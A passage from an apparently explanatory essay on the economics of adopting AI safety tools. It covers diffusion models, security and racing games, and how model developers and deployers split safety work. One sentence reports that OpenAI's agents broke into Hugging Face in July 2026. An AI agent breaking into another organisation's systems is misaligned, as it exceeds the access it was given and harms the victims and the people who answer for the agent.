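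A change in price expectations is another good test. Suppose that after 2.3 years, when set-up costs $500,000, the supplier credibly announces that the price will never fall again. Firms in the threshold model no longer have a reason to wait, so their threshold drops from $200,000 to $50,000. Adoption jumps from 24% to 76% and then stops. In the epidemic model, adoption continues along its curve because the firms that have not adopted are not waiting for a lower price.

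The processes can also combine. When early adopters lower the cost for later ones, as in Stokey's model, each adoption encourages more even though no firm lacks information. A rise in adoption after other firms adopt is therefore weak evidence that news is spreading. A firm may also need both to hear of a tool and to find it worthwhile. If half of all firms have heard of a tool, half would gain by adopting it now, and the two are independent, only a quarter will adopt.

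### Firms that wait for other firms

In the threshold model, a firm's decision doesn't depend on what other firms do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, a 1978 paper by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, uses "threshold" to mean the number or proportion of others who must act before a given person does. Someone might join a strike only once a fifth of their colleagues have joined. Here, "social threshold" means Granovetter's share of others, and "adoption threshold" still means a yearly benefit in dollars. The two are related, because Granovetter places the social threshold at the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs. But his benefits or costs depend on how many others have acted, whereas in the timing example they depend only on the firm and the date.

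Small differences in firms' social thresholds can have very large effects on adoption. Suppose ten banks are considering a filter. One will adopt whatever the others do, the next will adopt once one bank has, the next once two have, and so on up to a bank that waits for all nine others. The first bank's adoption leads the second to adopt, then the third, until all ten have adopted. If the second bank instead waits for two others, only the first bank adopts. Only one bank's threshold has changed, and the average threshold has barely moved, but adoption falls from 100% to 10%.

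The same thing happens in large groups when the spread of social thresholds changes. Suppose thousands of firms have social thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 30%. If the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, about 2% of the firms adopt unprompted and adoption stalls at about 4%. If it is 16 points, about 3% adopt unprompted and nearly all firms eventually adopt. Adoption almost stalls at around 8%, where each round adds less than half a percentage point. An observer at that stage could easily conclude that adoption had peaked.

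A less uniform group does better here because it contains more firms willing to go first. Real behaviour may be less fragile than in these examples. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) confirmed that small random changes in a group's thresholds can make a cascade fail, but found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such changes. Among the ten banks, a new head of security might install a filter without waiting for anyone, which could restart adoption.

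One reason for a firm to wait for others is that one user's experience proves little. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2018), in *Can Network Theory-based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, derive social thresholds from this kind of learning. Suppose that a firm initially thinks a tool is equally likely to be worthwhile or not, and that a user's report is correct with probability α. After n favourable reports and no unfavourable ones, treating the reports as independent, the firm believes that the tool is worthwhile with probability

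αⁿ / (αⁿ + (1 − α)ⁿ)

If α is 0.6, one report raises the probability to 60%, two raise it to 69% and three to 77%. A firm that needs to be 75% sure will wait for reports from three users. If α is 0.8, one report is enough. Reports on safety tools are probably unreliable, because a bank whose filter has caught nothing serious cannot easily tell whether the filter deterred attackers or nobody tried. If so, firms will want to hear from several users.

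In *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026), Almirall, Willmott and Cortés simulated 1,000 firms deciding whether to adopt digital technology. Each firm observed a few others and adopted when the share of those outperforming it that were already digital reached its "social threshold". A run counted as a cascade if at least half the firms adopted and adoption rose fast enough. When every firm had a threshold of 70%, 20% of runs produced cascades. Spreading the thresholds around the same average raised this to 99%. Giving 5% of firms much lower thresholds, while raising the others to keep the average the same, raised it to 86%.

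The advantage of a receptive minority depends on how the treatments are compared. In the main runs, lowering every firm's threshold a little raised the share of runs with cascades only to 36%. But when Almirall and colleagues matched the treatments by total shift in thresholds, lowering the average produced cascades in every run at the larger of two budgets, against 74% for the version with a receptive minority. The results also depend on who observes whom. With about four contacts per firm, no cascades occurred when a firm had to see at least two successful users. With larger groups of contacts and more initial users, cascades occurred under that rule too.

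The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, not how firms actually behave. Almirall and colleagues say that they did not calibrate it to real firms and do not offer it as a forecast. They also chose settings close to the point where cascades begin, to make differences visible. Its most doubtful assumption for safety tools is that digital firms grow ten times as fast as the others on average, which makes adopters easy to recognise as winners. Cascades disappeared when digital firms grew only one and a half to two times as fast. A filter that prevents an occasional loss is very unlikely to make a firm visibly outgrow its rivals.

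### Machine tools and overdrafts

The best-known attempt to test several explanations on the same data is Karshenas and Stoneman's *Rank, Stock, Order, and Epidemic Effects in the Diffusion of New Process Technologies* (1993). Besides the epidemic effect, they tested for three others. Under the rank effect, firms adopt at different dates because they differ in characteristics such as size. Under the stock effect, a firm gains less from adopting as more firms adopt. Under the order effect, its gain depends on its position in the order of adoption. The stock and order effects come from game theory, in which firms consider their rivals' choices.

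The data cover the use in British engineering of computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal according to a program. In 1981, researchers at the University of Newcastle surveyed plants in nine engineering and metalworking industries about when they had adopted various technologies. The working-paper version by Karshenas and Stoneman uses 1,056 of these plants. By 1980, twelve years after the first recorded adoption, 267 of them had the machines.

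Karshenas and Stoneman estimated each plant's hazard rate, the chance that a plant which has not yet adopted will do so in the next short interval:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(Xβ)

X includes the plant's size, the growth of its industry, the price of the machines and the expected change in that price, the number of earlier adopters, and the number expected to adopt soon. The coefficients β measure how much each variable matters, and the baseline h₀(t) reflects whatever X leaves out. The baseline would stay flat if the listed variables explained adoption completely, but if plants also learned from each other, it would rise over time, as the hazard does in the epidemic model.

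They found strong evidence of rank and learning effects. Larger plants and plants in growing industries adopted sooner, and the baseline likelihood of adoption rose steeply over time. Plants were less likely to adopt when the price was about to fall further, as the timing rule predicts. A version of the model in which plants ignored expected changes fitted the data significantly worse.

Karshenas and Stoneman found little evidence of stock or order effects. A stock effect should make adoption less likely as the number of adopters rises, but the estimate had the opposite sign. When they treated all the plants as one industry, the variables for the order effect were jointly significant. But when they looked at the nine industries separately, where plants are more likely to compete, the estimated order effect had the wrong sign for 70% of plants.

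The evidence for learning is indirect, because a rising baseline could reflect anything omitted from the list that made adoption more attractive over time, such as better machines. Karshenas and Stoneman call their neglect of the supply side the paper's major omission. The Ontario study found that better designs were the main reason reapers spread, so the omission could matter here too. On the other hand, Karshenas and Stoneman point out that leaving out relevant differences between plants should normally make the baseline appear to fall, which makes its steep rise more impressive.

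The survey also missed plants that had closed before 1981. To check whether this distorted their results, Karshenas and Stoneman followed the surveyed plants until 1986. Among adopters, the date of adoption did not predict closure, but 29% of non-adopters closed, compared with 19% of adopters. If the pattern was similar in the 1970s, the survey overstates how widely the machines had spread.

Later researchers found little evidence of stock or order effects until Fusaro (2009), in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects of Technology Adoption*, studied bounce protection, a service in which a bank covers cheques that a customer's account cannot, usually for a fee. Fusaro refined the earlier method and found evidence of order effects and possibly of stock effects. The results may differ from those of the British study because of the method or the product. Banks sell bounce protection directly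 to customers, who may not move once they have settled with a bank, so adopting early could be worth more there than in metal cutting. Safety tools could resemble either product, since an internal monitor is more like a machine tool, while a filter that helps a supplier win cautious customers is more like bounce protection.

### Cheaper tools or better information

If the threshold model is right, a government can speed up adoption by making tools cheaper. In the invented example, if it permanently pays half the set-up cost, the share of firms adopting at once rises from 8% to 24%, and the halfway date moves from 4.6 years to 2.3. If the offer expired today, about 53% would adopt at once, because more firms would gain more by accepting it than by waiting for the ordinary price to fall. A firm with a benefit of $100,000, for example, would gain $0.50m by accepting and $0.47m by waiting. The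 subsidy is worth paying for only if the tool protects people outside the firm. Otherwise the government is paying firms to buy earlier than they should, and some of the money goes to the 8% that would have bought anyway.

Funding research into cheaper tools raises adoption more slowly. If firms learn today that the set-up cost will fall at 60% a year instead of 30%, only about 3% adopt immediately. Total adoption overtakes the original curve after 1.9 years and reaches half of all firms after 3.2 years. David similarly warns that when industrial policy promises faster innovation, firms can delay adopting because they expect today's equipment to become obsolete.

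If the epidemic model is right, a government should spread information and create visible users. In the invented epidemic example, doubling the initial share of users to 17% brings the halfway date forward by 1.5 years. In an invented Bass curve with no initial users and q at 0.5, doubling p from 0.02 to 0.04 brings the halfway date forward from 6.3 years to 5.0. A subsidy would do little in these examples unless it created users whose experience other firms could learn from. Under the threshold model, an information campaign would do nothing because firms already know everything relevant.

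Experimental evidence from farming suggests that the choice of demonstrators matters. Beaman and colleagues studied pit planting, a method of growing maize that can raise yields substantially and that few farmers in Malawi knew. In each of 200 villages, agricultural advisers trained a pair of farmers to demonstrate it. In some villages, chosen at random, the advisers picked the pair in their usual way. In the others, the researchers picked the pair by applying network theory to maps of who learned from whom. Over about three years, adoption grew from zero to about 10% overall, and it was 3 percentage points higher where the researchers picked the pair than where the advisers did. In 45% of the villages where the advisers picked, nobody beyond the trained pair adopted the method.

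The results suggested that most farmers needed to learn from several people before adopting. If firms also need to hear from several users, demonstrators should have contacts in common. If one user is enough to persuade a firm, demonstrators should be far apart, so that they don't tell the same firms twice. A regulator promoting monitors for AI agents might therefore do better to help three banks whose security teams know each other than to help a bank, a hospital and an airline. This extrapolates from farmers to firms, but a regulator could test it with its own randomised trial.

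Measures that seem complementary can work against each other. David describes a government that strengthens patents to encourage innovation while paying to tell firms about the benefits of new technologies. Suppliers then have more market power and better-informed customers, so they may set higher initial prices. In the threshold model, higher prices raise the adoption threshold, so the campaign could slow the spread of the tools it promotes.

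## When one firm's adoption changes another's choice

Besides spreading news, competing firms take each other's customers, and an accident at one can hurt the rest. One firm's adoption of a tool can therefore raise or lower that tool's value to another firm.

### Identical firms that adopt years apart

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) models two identical firms deciding when to install a cost-cutting innovation. Waiting makes installation cheaper, but the firm that moves first can profit at the other's expense. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of such models, describes their two main assumptions, which are that a firm loses profit when only its rival adopts and that the first adopter gains more from adopting than the second does.

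Suppose two firms sell chatbots to hospitals. A firm that adds a safety filter wins some customers from its rival and some hospitals that would otherwise buy no chatbot. The firms' yearly profits are as follows.

| Firms with a filter | Profit with the filter | Profit without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | $1.00m |
| One | $1.20m | $0.98m |
| Both | $1.08m | – |

The first firm to adopt gains $200,000 a year. The second gains $100,000, going from $0.98m to $1.08m. If set-up costs are the same as in the timing example, these gains reach the adoption threshold after 2.3 and 4.6 years, which are the equilibrium dates. Neither firm can do better by changing its date while the other's stays fixed, and the model doesn't determine which firm goes first. This is the simplest case of the stock effect. In a second paper, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981),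 she shows that adoption stays spread out over time even with infinitely many identical firms.

The result depends on both firms committing to a date at the start. Compared with a world without the filter, the first adopter gains $435,000 in today's money and the second $314,000, so each would rather be first. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) dropped this assumption and let firms respond to each other. If one firm plans to adopt after 2.3 years, its rival does better by adopting slightly earlier, so the first firm plans to adopt earlier still. The undercutting stops at the date when adopting first gains a firm no more than adopting second, which in the example is about two months from now. The other firm still waits 4.6 years, and each gains $276,000.

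The threat of a rival adopting first brings the first filter forward by more than two years. Adopting earlier costs the firms money but benefits anyone the filter protects. Both firms would prefer to adopt together after 5.4 years and earn $351,000 each, but neither could trust the other to wait. Fudenberg and Tirole find that late joint adoption can be an equilibrium when the gain from moving first is small enough. In that case, rivals may put off a safety tool for years without ever discussing it.

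### When a reputation for safety works like a head start

A reputation for safety fits these models if it moves customers from one firm to another. For that to happen, hospitals must be able to tell which chatbot has the filter and care enough to switch. They don't see an internal monitor, so its value to the firm doesn't depend on what the rival does, and the plain timing rule applies.

One firm's reputation for safety can also benefit its rivals. If a hospital director reads about one safe chatbot and starts to trust chatbots in general, the firm that adopted safety tools first has paid for a benefit its rival shares, so each firm would rather let the other go first.

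The first adopter may also be spending money to find out whether a filter wins customers. Hoppe describes a model in which the first adoption reveals to everyone whether an innovation is worth having. Firms race to adopt if success is likely enough, and otherwise they wait for each other. The switch from racing to waiting is abrupt, and in the hospital example it comes when the chance of success falls to about 75%. The first firm adopts after 1.8 years if the chance is 80%, but after 6.6 years if it is 70%. A modest loss of confidence in the filter would therefore delay its adoption by almost five years.

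In *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, Hendricks (1992) examined firms' reputations for innovating rather than imitating. According to Hoppe, he found that uncertainty about a rival's ability to innovate tends to delay the first adoption and lets firms keep part of the advantage of going first. A developer that expects its rivals only to copy it has less reason to adopt quickly.

There is little evidence that firms race to adopt. Karshenas and Stoneman found hardly any sign of stock or order effects among users of machine tools. Hoppe does report one supporting study, of American newspapers in the 1960s. Where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt offset printing presses than a paper that still had a rival. She also reports a study of 50 markets that counted failed pioneers as well as successful ones. Almost half the pioneers failed, and later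 entrants did better on average.

### Harm that arrives through another firm

A firm can also harm others by not adopting. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens the bags it checks in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not, which makes its own screening less valuable.

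In their model, an unprotected firm suffers a loss L from its own failure with probability p. If the other firm is unprotected, its failure can also cause the loss, with probability q. Protection costs c and removes only the firm's own risk. The loss can happen only once, so protection is worth pL if the other firm protects itself and pL(1 − q) if it does not.

In a made-up example, p is 20%, q is 10% and L is 1,000. Protection is worth 200 to a firm if the other firm also protects itself, and 180 if the other doesn't. The table gives one firm's expected costs, including the 190 it pays for the tool if it protects itself.

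| | Other firm protects | Other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 190 | 290 |
| Do not protect | 200 | 280 |

Each firm does best by copying the other, so either both protect or neither does. Each bears an expected cost of 280 if neither protects, compared with 190 if both do. If one firm can convince the other that it will protect itself, the other will want to do the same, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would stay unprotected whatever the other did. A penalty of slightly more than 10 for staying unprotected would also lead both to protect, so neither would ever pay it.

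Differences in cost can also solve the problem. If protection costs one of the firms 170, it protects itself whatever the other does, since the tool is always worth at least 180 to it. The other firm, whose cost is 190, then adopts because its neighbour is protected, an effect called tipping. In the threshold model, differences between firms only spread adoption out over time, but here a firm with low costs can lead another to adopt when it otherwise never would have.

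*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the game to larger groups. In its example, screening costs two airlines 85 each, and a third airline passes on far more dangerous bags than they do. Until the third airline screens, the others would each pay at most 75 for screening. Once it does, they would each pay up to 90, so both adopt. If screening costs one of them 95 instead, the airline with the cost of 85 adopts first and the other then follows. The third airline's own costs may be too high for it to start screening voluntarily.

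Heal and Kunreuther call the smallest group of firms whose adoption leads all the others to adopt a minimal critical coalition. If each firm is equally likely to pass its failures to any of the others, the coalition consists of the firms that impose the most risk on the rest. A regulator that persuades those firms may not need to persuade the others.

Tipping is harder to start if one failure can damage everyone. An unscreened bomb destroys one plane, but a virus on one computer may infect the whole network. Kunreuther and Heal show that the value of protecting one computer on such a network shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected computers grows. With the invented numbers above, protection is worth about 70 to a firm with ten unprotected neighbours and about 24 to a firm with twenty.

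### How well AI firms fit the game

One AI firm's failure can harm another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and no filter or monitor on Hugging Face's own models would have prevented OpenAI's failure. A serious incident at one developer might also harm the others more broadly, by making customers distrust every developer or leading a government to restrict them all.

The closest case in the original research is in Heal and Kunreuther's *You Can Only Die Once* (2002), which considers small neighbouring countries with one nuclear reactor each, where a meltdown in any of them contaminates all. If an unprotected reactor has a 10% chance of melting down and the loss is 1,000, safeguards are worth 100 to a country whose neighbour has them and 90 to one whose neighbour does not. An AI incident resembles a meltdown only if it does as much damage to the other developers as to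 the one responsible. Customers may well punish the responsible firm more, or even move to its rivals. In that case a firm can gain business from a rival's carelessness, and the model does not apply.

The loss must also be one that can happen only once, such as bankruptcy or a ban on a whole type of product. Most losses from AI errors and misuse add up across incidents. If a second incident costs as much as the first, the tool in the invented case is worth 200 whatever the other firm does. Heal and Kunreuther use acid rain as their example of harm that adds up, and such harm can lead to a true prisoner's dilemma. If a second incident does half as much damage as the first, the tool is worth 190 when the other firm is unprotected. If the second does twice as much damage, because the public forgives one incident but not two, the other firm's lack of protection raises the tool's value to 220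 and becomes a reason to adopt.

A firm has less reason to adopt a safety tool if a rival could cause an incident that permanently closes the whole industry, because the firm may not survive to enjoy the later benefits. In another invented case, a firm has four rivals, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing such an incident. The firm should add four percentage points to its discount rate, which raises the adoption threshold in the timing example from $400,000 to $440,000 a year. A firm with a yearly benefit of $400,000 would then wait about four months instead of adopting at once. Rivals' carelessness alone would therefore seldom stop a firm adopting a tool it would otherwise want, unless the shared risk was much larger.

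Deliberate misuse differs from accidents because attackers can choose their targets. Heal and Kunreuther argue that as more airlines improve their security, terrorists will concentrate on those that have not. Similarly, if nine of ten chatbots refuse to help with fraud, fraudsters will move to the tenth. The firm that owns it then has a stronger reason to buy a filter, provided the misuse hurts the firm through lawsuits, bad publicity or lost customers.

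Firms must also be able to see what others have done. A developer can try a few dangerous requests on a rival's public chatbot to see whether it refuses them, but it cannot easily check whether the rival monitors the agents it uses internally. Adoption is therefore more likely to spread from one firm to another for filters on public products than for internal monitors.

### When safety work costs speed

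The security game does not account for safety tools that slow a firm down. If a developer delays a release to investigate an alert, customers may go to a rival that did not. The rival's choice then changes the cost of the tool as well as its benefit. This matters much more for some tools than for others. A filter that adds 1% to the computing bill causes almost no delay, whereas a monitor whose alerts halt training for 11 days might make a firm lose its lead.

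In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking developers would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses a development speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing) and can change it at any time. The safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. If the more capable firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk stays the same or rises as that firm goes further above the threshold.

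A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both advance together at full speed, the profits of both grow at α − β. In the simplest version, the yearly risk above the threshold is a constant λ. Two firms that start level with the threshold are then better off if both keep pace with it than if both race forever, provided that

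λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 6% a year and safety advances at half the full speed of development. Slowing down costs three percentage points of growth, so it is worthwhile when the yearly risk of disaster is above about 3%.

But either firm might break away, even if both prefer restraint. Fudenberg and Koh therefore compare two strategies. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, which they call pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold move along it together. A firm that gets ahead may go some distance above the threshold, but then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. A firm that is behind always races, because of the two firms' capabilities, only the leader's affects the risk.

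If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is intermediate, both are equilibria, as protecting and not protecting are in the security game. If it is high, only pacing is. Racing can persist at intermediate risk because the faster firm determines the danger, so a firm cannot reduce it by slowing down while its rival races. Racing fails at high risk because a firm with a lead can reduce the danger by pausing and has enough reason to do so.

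Pacing is easier to sustain when safety advances faster, when disaster is more likely and when firms care more about future profits. But racing remains an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as development can. Pacing is harder to sustain when rivals see new capabilities only after a delay, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before they respond. Developers often use models internally before releasing them, so outside checks on internal models might support restraint even if they made no model safer.

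In this model, safety improves by itself and costs the firms nothing, so the model explains when firms might pause but not when they would buy a monitor or test an AI system more thoroughly. It also leaves out harm to anyone other than the firms. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to slow down if they took some account of social losses.

### Racing in the laboratory

Researchers have had people and language models play simplified development races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) used a game that Domingos and Han had earlier tested on people. In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. Safe development moves a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development moves it 1.5. A company whose rival plays safe earns 1 point for playing safe and 2.4 for playing unsafe. If its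 rival plays unsafe, it earns 0.6 for playing safe and 2 for playing unsafe.

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is further ahead wins 100 points, and companies that tie share them. A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out all its points. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90% for each race. Companies that finish behind don't face this risk.

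The table below, calculated from these rules, gives a company's average score when it and its rival each make one choice and keep it in every round.

| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, a company does better playing unsafe whatever its rival does, and two unsafe companies do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, a company does better by matching its rival. Among these fixed strategies, the game then has the same structure as the security game, although the setback hits only the winner.

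This becomes more complicated when firms can respond to their rival. In Domingos and Han's theoretical model, the most common strategy at 10% is always to play unsafely. At 60%, it is to start unsafely and then copy the rival, and at 90%, it is to start safely and then copy the rival.

Pham and colleagues report that the human experiment found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% conditions, the comparison Domingos and Han had planned. One possible reason is that matching the rival is the better choice in both conditions, as the table shows. Later, unplanned analyses linked unsafe play to the rival's previous choice, whether a player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. These findings fit the idea that firms' early choices matter, but they are exploratory and need confirmation.

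Pham and colleagues tested seven language models in races with two to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they used 41 questions to check whether the models understood the game, including its rules, payoffs and current state. Some models recalled the rules well but lost track of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Describing the same game differently could change the models' choices. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded differently to rivals, and unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. The results are evidence of how language models handle such games, but very weak evidence of how the firms that build them would behave.

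### When others' adoption is a reason to free-ride

A vaccinated person is less likely to infect others, so each vaccination reduces everyone else's need for one. Heal and Kunreuther contrast this with luggage screening. The next person gains a lot from vaccination if nobody else is vaccinated, but little if nearly everybody is. So even among identical people, some get vaccinated and others do not.

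Some safety tools, like vaccines, also protect those who don't use them. In another invented case, two deployers rent the same model, which has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would cost each of them 1,000. Either can find the flaw by running a test for 190, and the developer then fixes it for both. The test is worth 200 to a deployer if the other does not test, and nothing if it does. Exactly one of them will test, and each would prefer it to be the other. The costs and probabilities are almost the same as in the security game, but the outcome is very different because one firm's test also benefits the other.

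A firm has a reason to adopt a safety tool after others do if their adoption makes its own protection more effective, sends attackers towards it or draws away its customers. A rival's decision to slow down can also give a firm a reason to slow down, because it would lose less of its market by doing so. A firm has a reason to free-ride when it can benefit from the first adopter's findings, fixes or good reputation without paying to adopt the tool itself.

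One firm's use of a tool can give its competitors reasons both to adopt it and to go without it. A deployer that publishes its test results may lead customers to demand tests from its competitors, but it may also save those competitors the trouble of testing. If it instead publishes a certificate that it tested its finished product, and reports the flaws only to the developer of the model they share, competitors benefit from any repair to the model but need their own tests to earn a certificate.

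## Who adopts in the AI supply chain: model developers or their customers

A developer usually serves many deployers, so a filter built into its model protects all their products. Suppose 50 deployers rent the same model, and a filter would be worth $20,000 a year to each. At the set-up costs in the timing example, a deployer buying its own filter would wait ten years. The developer pays for set-up only once, so it would adopt immediately if it could recover 40% of the filter's combined value of $1m a year from its customers. If it could recover only 20%, it would wait 2.3 years.

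Model developers are better placed to do some kinds of safety work, and their customers are better placed to do others. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that blocking prohibited content works more reliably at the level of the model than through overlapping safeguards at every firm that builds on it. But a travel agency knows better than the developer which bookings its agent may cancel. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects to placing every duty on one party, because that party would then be responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a principle from Shavell's work on accident law: liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and if several parties can each reduce it, any that bears no liability will tend to do too little.

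Three recent models describe how developers and deployers divide safety work when each pursues its own profit. Tsoy models deployers that compete with each other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add a regulator that sets minimum safety levels. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a deployer that finds it costly to switch suppliers (lock-in).

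| | Tsoy | Laufer and colleagues | Burnat and Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | One developer, two or more competing deployers | One developer, one deployer, a regulator | One developer, one deployer, fixed rules on audits and penalties |
| Order of moves | Developer invests in safety; deployers negotiate fees; deployers add safety work; deployers choose output | Regulator sets minimum levels; firms agree how to split revenue; developer invests; deployer adds safety work | Developer chooses how easy the model is to audit and how much harm to prevent; deployer adopts and chooses how closely to monitor |
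| Developer's payoff | Fees, minus computing and safety costs | Its share of revenue, minus its safety costs | A fixed gain from adoption, minus the costs of audits and prevention and expected penalties |
| Deployer's payoff | Sales, minus production costs, accident losses, the fee and its safety costs | The rest of the revenue, minus its safety costs | The product's value, minus set-up, monitoring and harm it cannot recover |

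### Competing deployers and a developer that earns fees

In Tsoy's model, safety work means collecting data and training the model on it to make accidents rarer. Only deployers lose money from accidents, and the developer invests because deployers will pay more for a safer model. If the developer collects n units of data and a deployer adds k, the deployer's product has a safety level of k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's data suit the deployer's task less well. Each deployer has a target level, k_m, and adds only what the developer has left undone:

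k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the size of the losses that training can reduce, β measures how quickly data reduce them, and λ is the cost of a unit of data. Competition affects the target through A, which measures how much profit a deployer loses when its cost per sale rises. With m deployers whose products have similarity γ, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones, A is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times the value that would maximise the industry's profit. For ten deployers with γ at 0.5, this factor is 4, and if β is 1, each deployer's target is twice the level that would maximise industry profit. The target is higher because a deployer that cuts its accident losses takes some customers from its rivals, which benefits the deployer but not the industry as a whole.

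This extra safety may still be good for customers. Tsoy's broader benchmark, market welfare, is industry profit plus customers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products. With two deployers and γ still at 0.5, each deployer aims for more safety than would maximize industry profit but less than would maximize market welfare. Market welfare omits the harm that accidents do to customers, which Tsoy adds in an extension. Counting that harm raises the best level of safety if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, counting the harm may lower that level, because safer products sell more and every sale carries some risk that training cannot remove.

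The developer may do too little because it collects only part of what it saves its customers. Suppose ten deployers each have a target of 8, ρ is 0.5 and a unit of data costs the same for everyone. The model starts with one free unit of baseline safety. The cheapest arrangement is for the developer to reach 25 units, which gives every product a level of 5, and for each deployer to add 3. If the developer and the deployers have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the developer stops at 6.25 units and each deployer adds 5.5. At that point, one more unit from the developer would save the deployers 2 units in total, but the developer would collect only half of that, which just covers its cost. With a fee per token, the developer would stop at about 4.1 units, because the fee also reduces deployers' sales, so they will pay less in total.

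In this example, the developer's shortfall raises the total cost from 54 units to 60.25 without making anyone less safe, since every product still reaches 8. If a rule made the developer collect 25 units, the deployers would together gain 12.5 units and the developer would lose 6.25. They would all gain if the deployers jointly paid the developer to do more, but separate fee negotiations don't produce that payment. The developer's return grows with the number of deployers. By the time it has 32, it supplies the whole target, and safety depends on the developer alone.

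Tsoy also considers deployers with different costs and losses, so each has its own target. The target is higher for firms that sell more or lose more from accidents. If the developer provides a level of 2.5, a bank with a target of 8 adds 5.5, while a dental practice with a target of 2 adds nothing. This is a rank effect, and it would hold even if small deployers knew about other tools.

Minimum safety levels never lower safety in Tsoy's model, but weak ones may not raise it. A minimum of 7 for finished products changes nothing if deployers already aim for 8. If the developer must do at least 36 units of safety work, which gives a level of 6, deployers cut their own contribution to 2 and products stay at 8. Only a developer minimum above 64 units would make products safer. Strict minimums also reduce profits, so deployers may stop using the developer's AI model, or the developer may leave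 the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement.

In Tsoy's model, moving some of the deployers' existing liability to the developer changes only the fee, because the developer passes the cost on to them. This seems to contradict the principle from accident law, but the model assumes that every deployer can negotiate with the developer. A bank might be able to, but a dental practice pays the list price, so it cannot reward the developer for safety through its fee.

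### How a weak minimum can lower safety

Laufer and colleagues describe safety as a single number that raises revenue. In their worked example, each unit of safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue. The developer raises safety from zero to x at a cost of x², and the deployer raises it from x to y at a cost of (y − x)². If they split the revenue equally, their payoffs are

Developer: y/2 − x²

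Deployer: y/2 − (y − x)²

Without rules, each contributes 0.25 because each gets only half the revenue from an extra unit. The table compares this outcome with the outcomes under two sets of rules, with revenue split equally in every case.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
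| Final product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and final product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The minimum of 0.49 lowers safety even though it is below the level the firms had chosen. Without it, the deployer adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so any cut by the developer makes the final product less safe and less profitable. With the minimum, the deployer has to make up any shortfall, so the developer stops investing and its revenue falls by only 2%. The deployer accepts this because otherwise it would have no product and earn nothing.

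In Laufer and colleagues' version, the two firms renegotiate their revenue split after the regulator announces the rule, choosing the split that maximises their combined payoff. The developer then receives about 88% of the revenue, each firm contributes 0.245 to safety, and the deployer's payoff is zero. Safety still falls to 0.49.

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and the lowest of these lowers it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split in which both firms get a share, some minimum just below the unregulated level lowers safety. The effect can also occur with more than one deployer. In their example with three fields of use, a minimum for deployers alone lowered safety in two of the fields and in total.

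Minimums for both firms work better because each firm can rely on the other to do its part. Both would be better off if each contributed 0.5, but without rules the deployer, which moves last, would gain by adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms ask for regulation. A firm in this position could sincerely want regulation, though the example isn't evidence that any particular firm's request is sincere.

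Regulators would find it difficult to use these results directly, because to avoid setting a harmful minimum safety level, they would need to know what level the firms would choose without one. The model also assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it in proportion, which fits a chatbot's rate of wrong answers better than a monitor that customers never see.

### Why Tsoy's model has no backfiring

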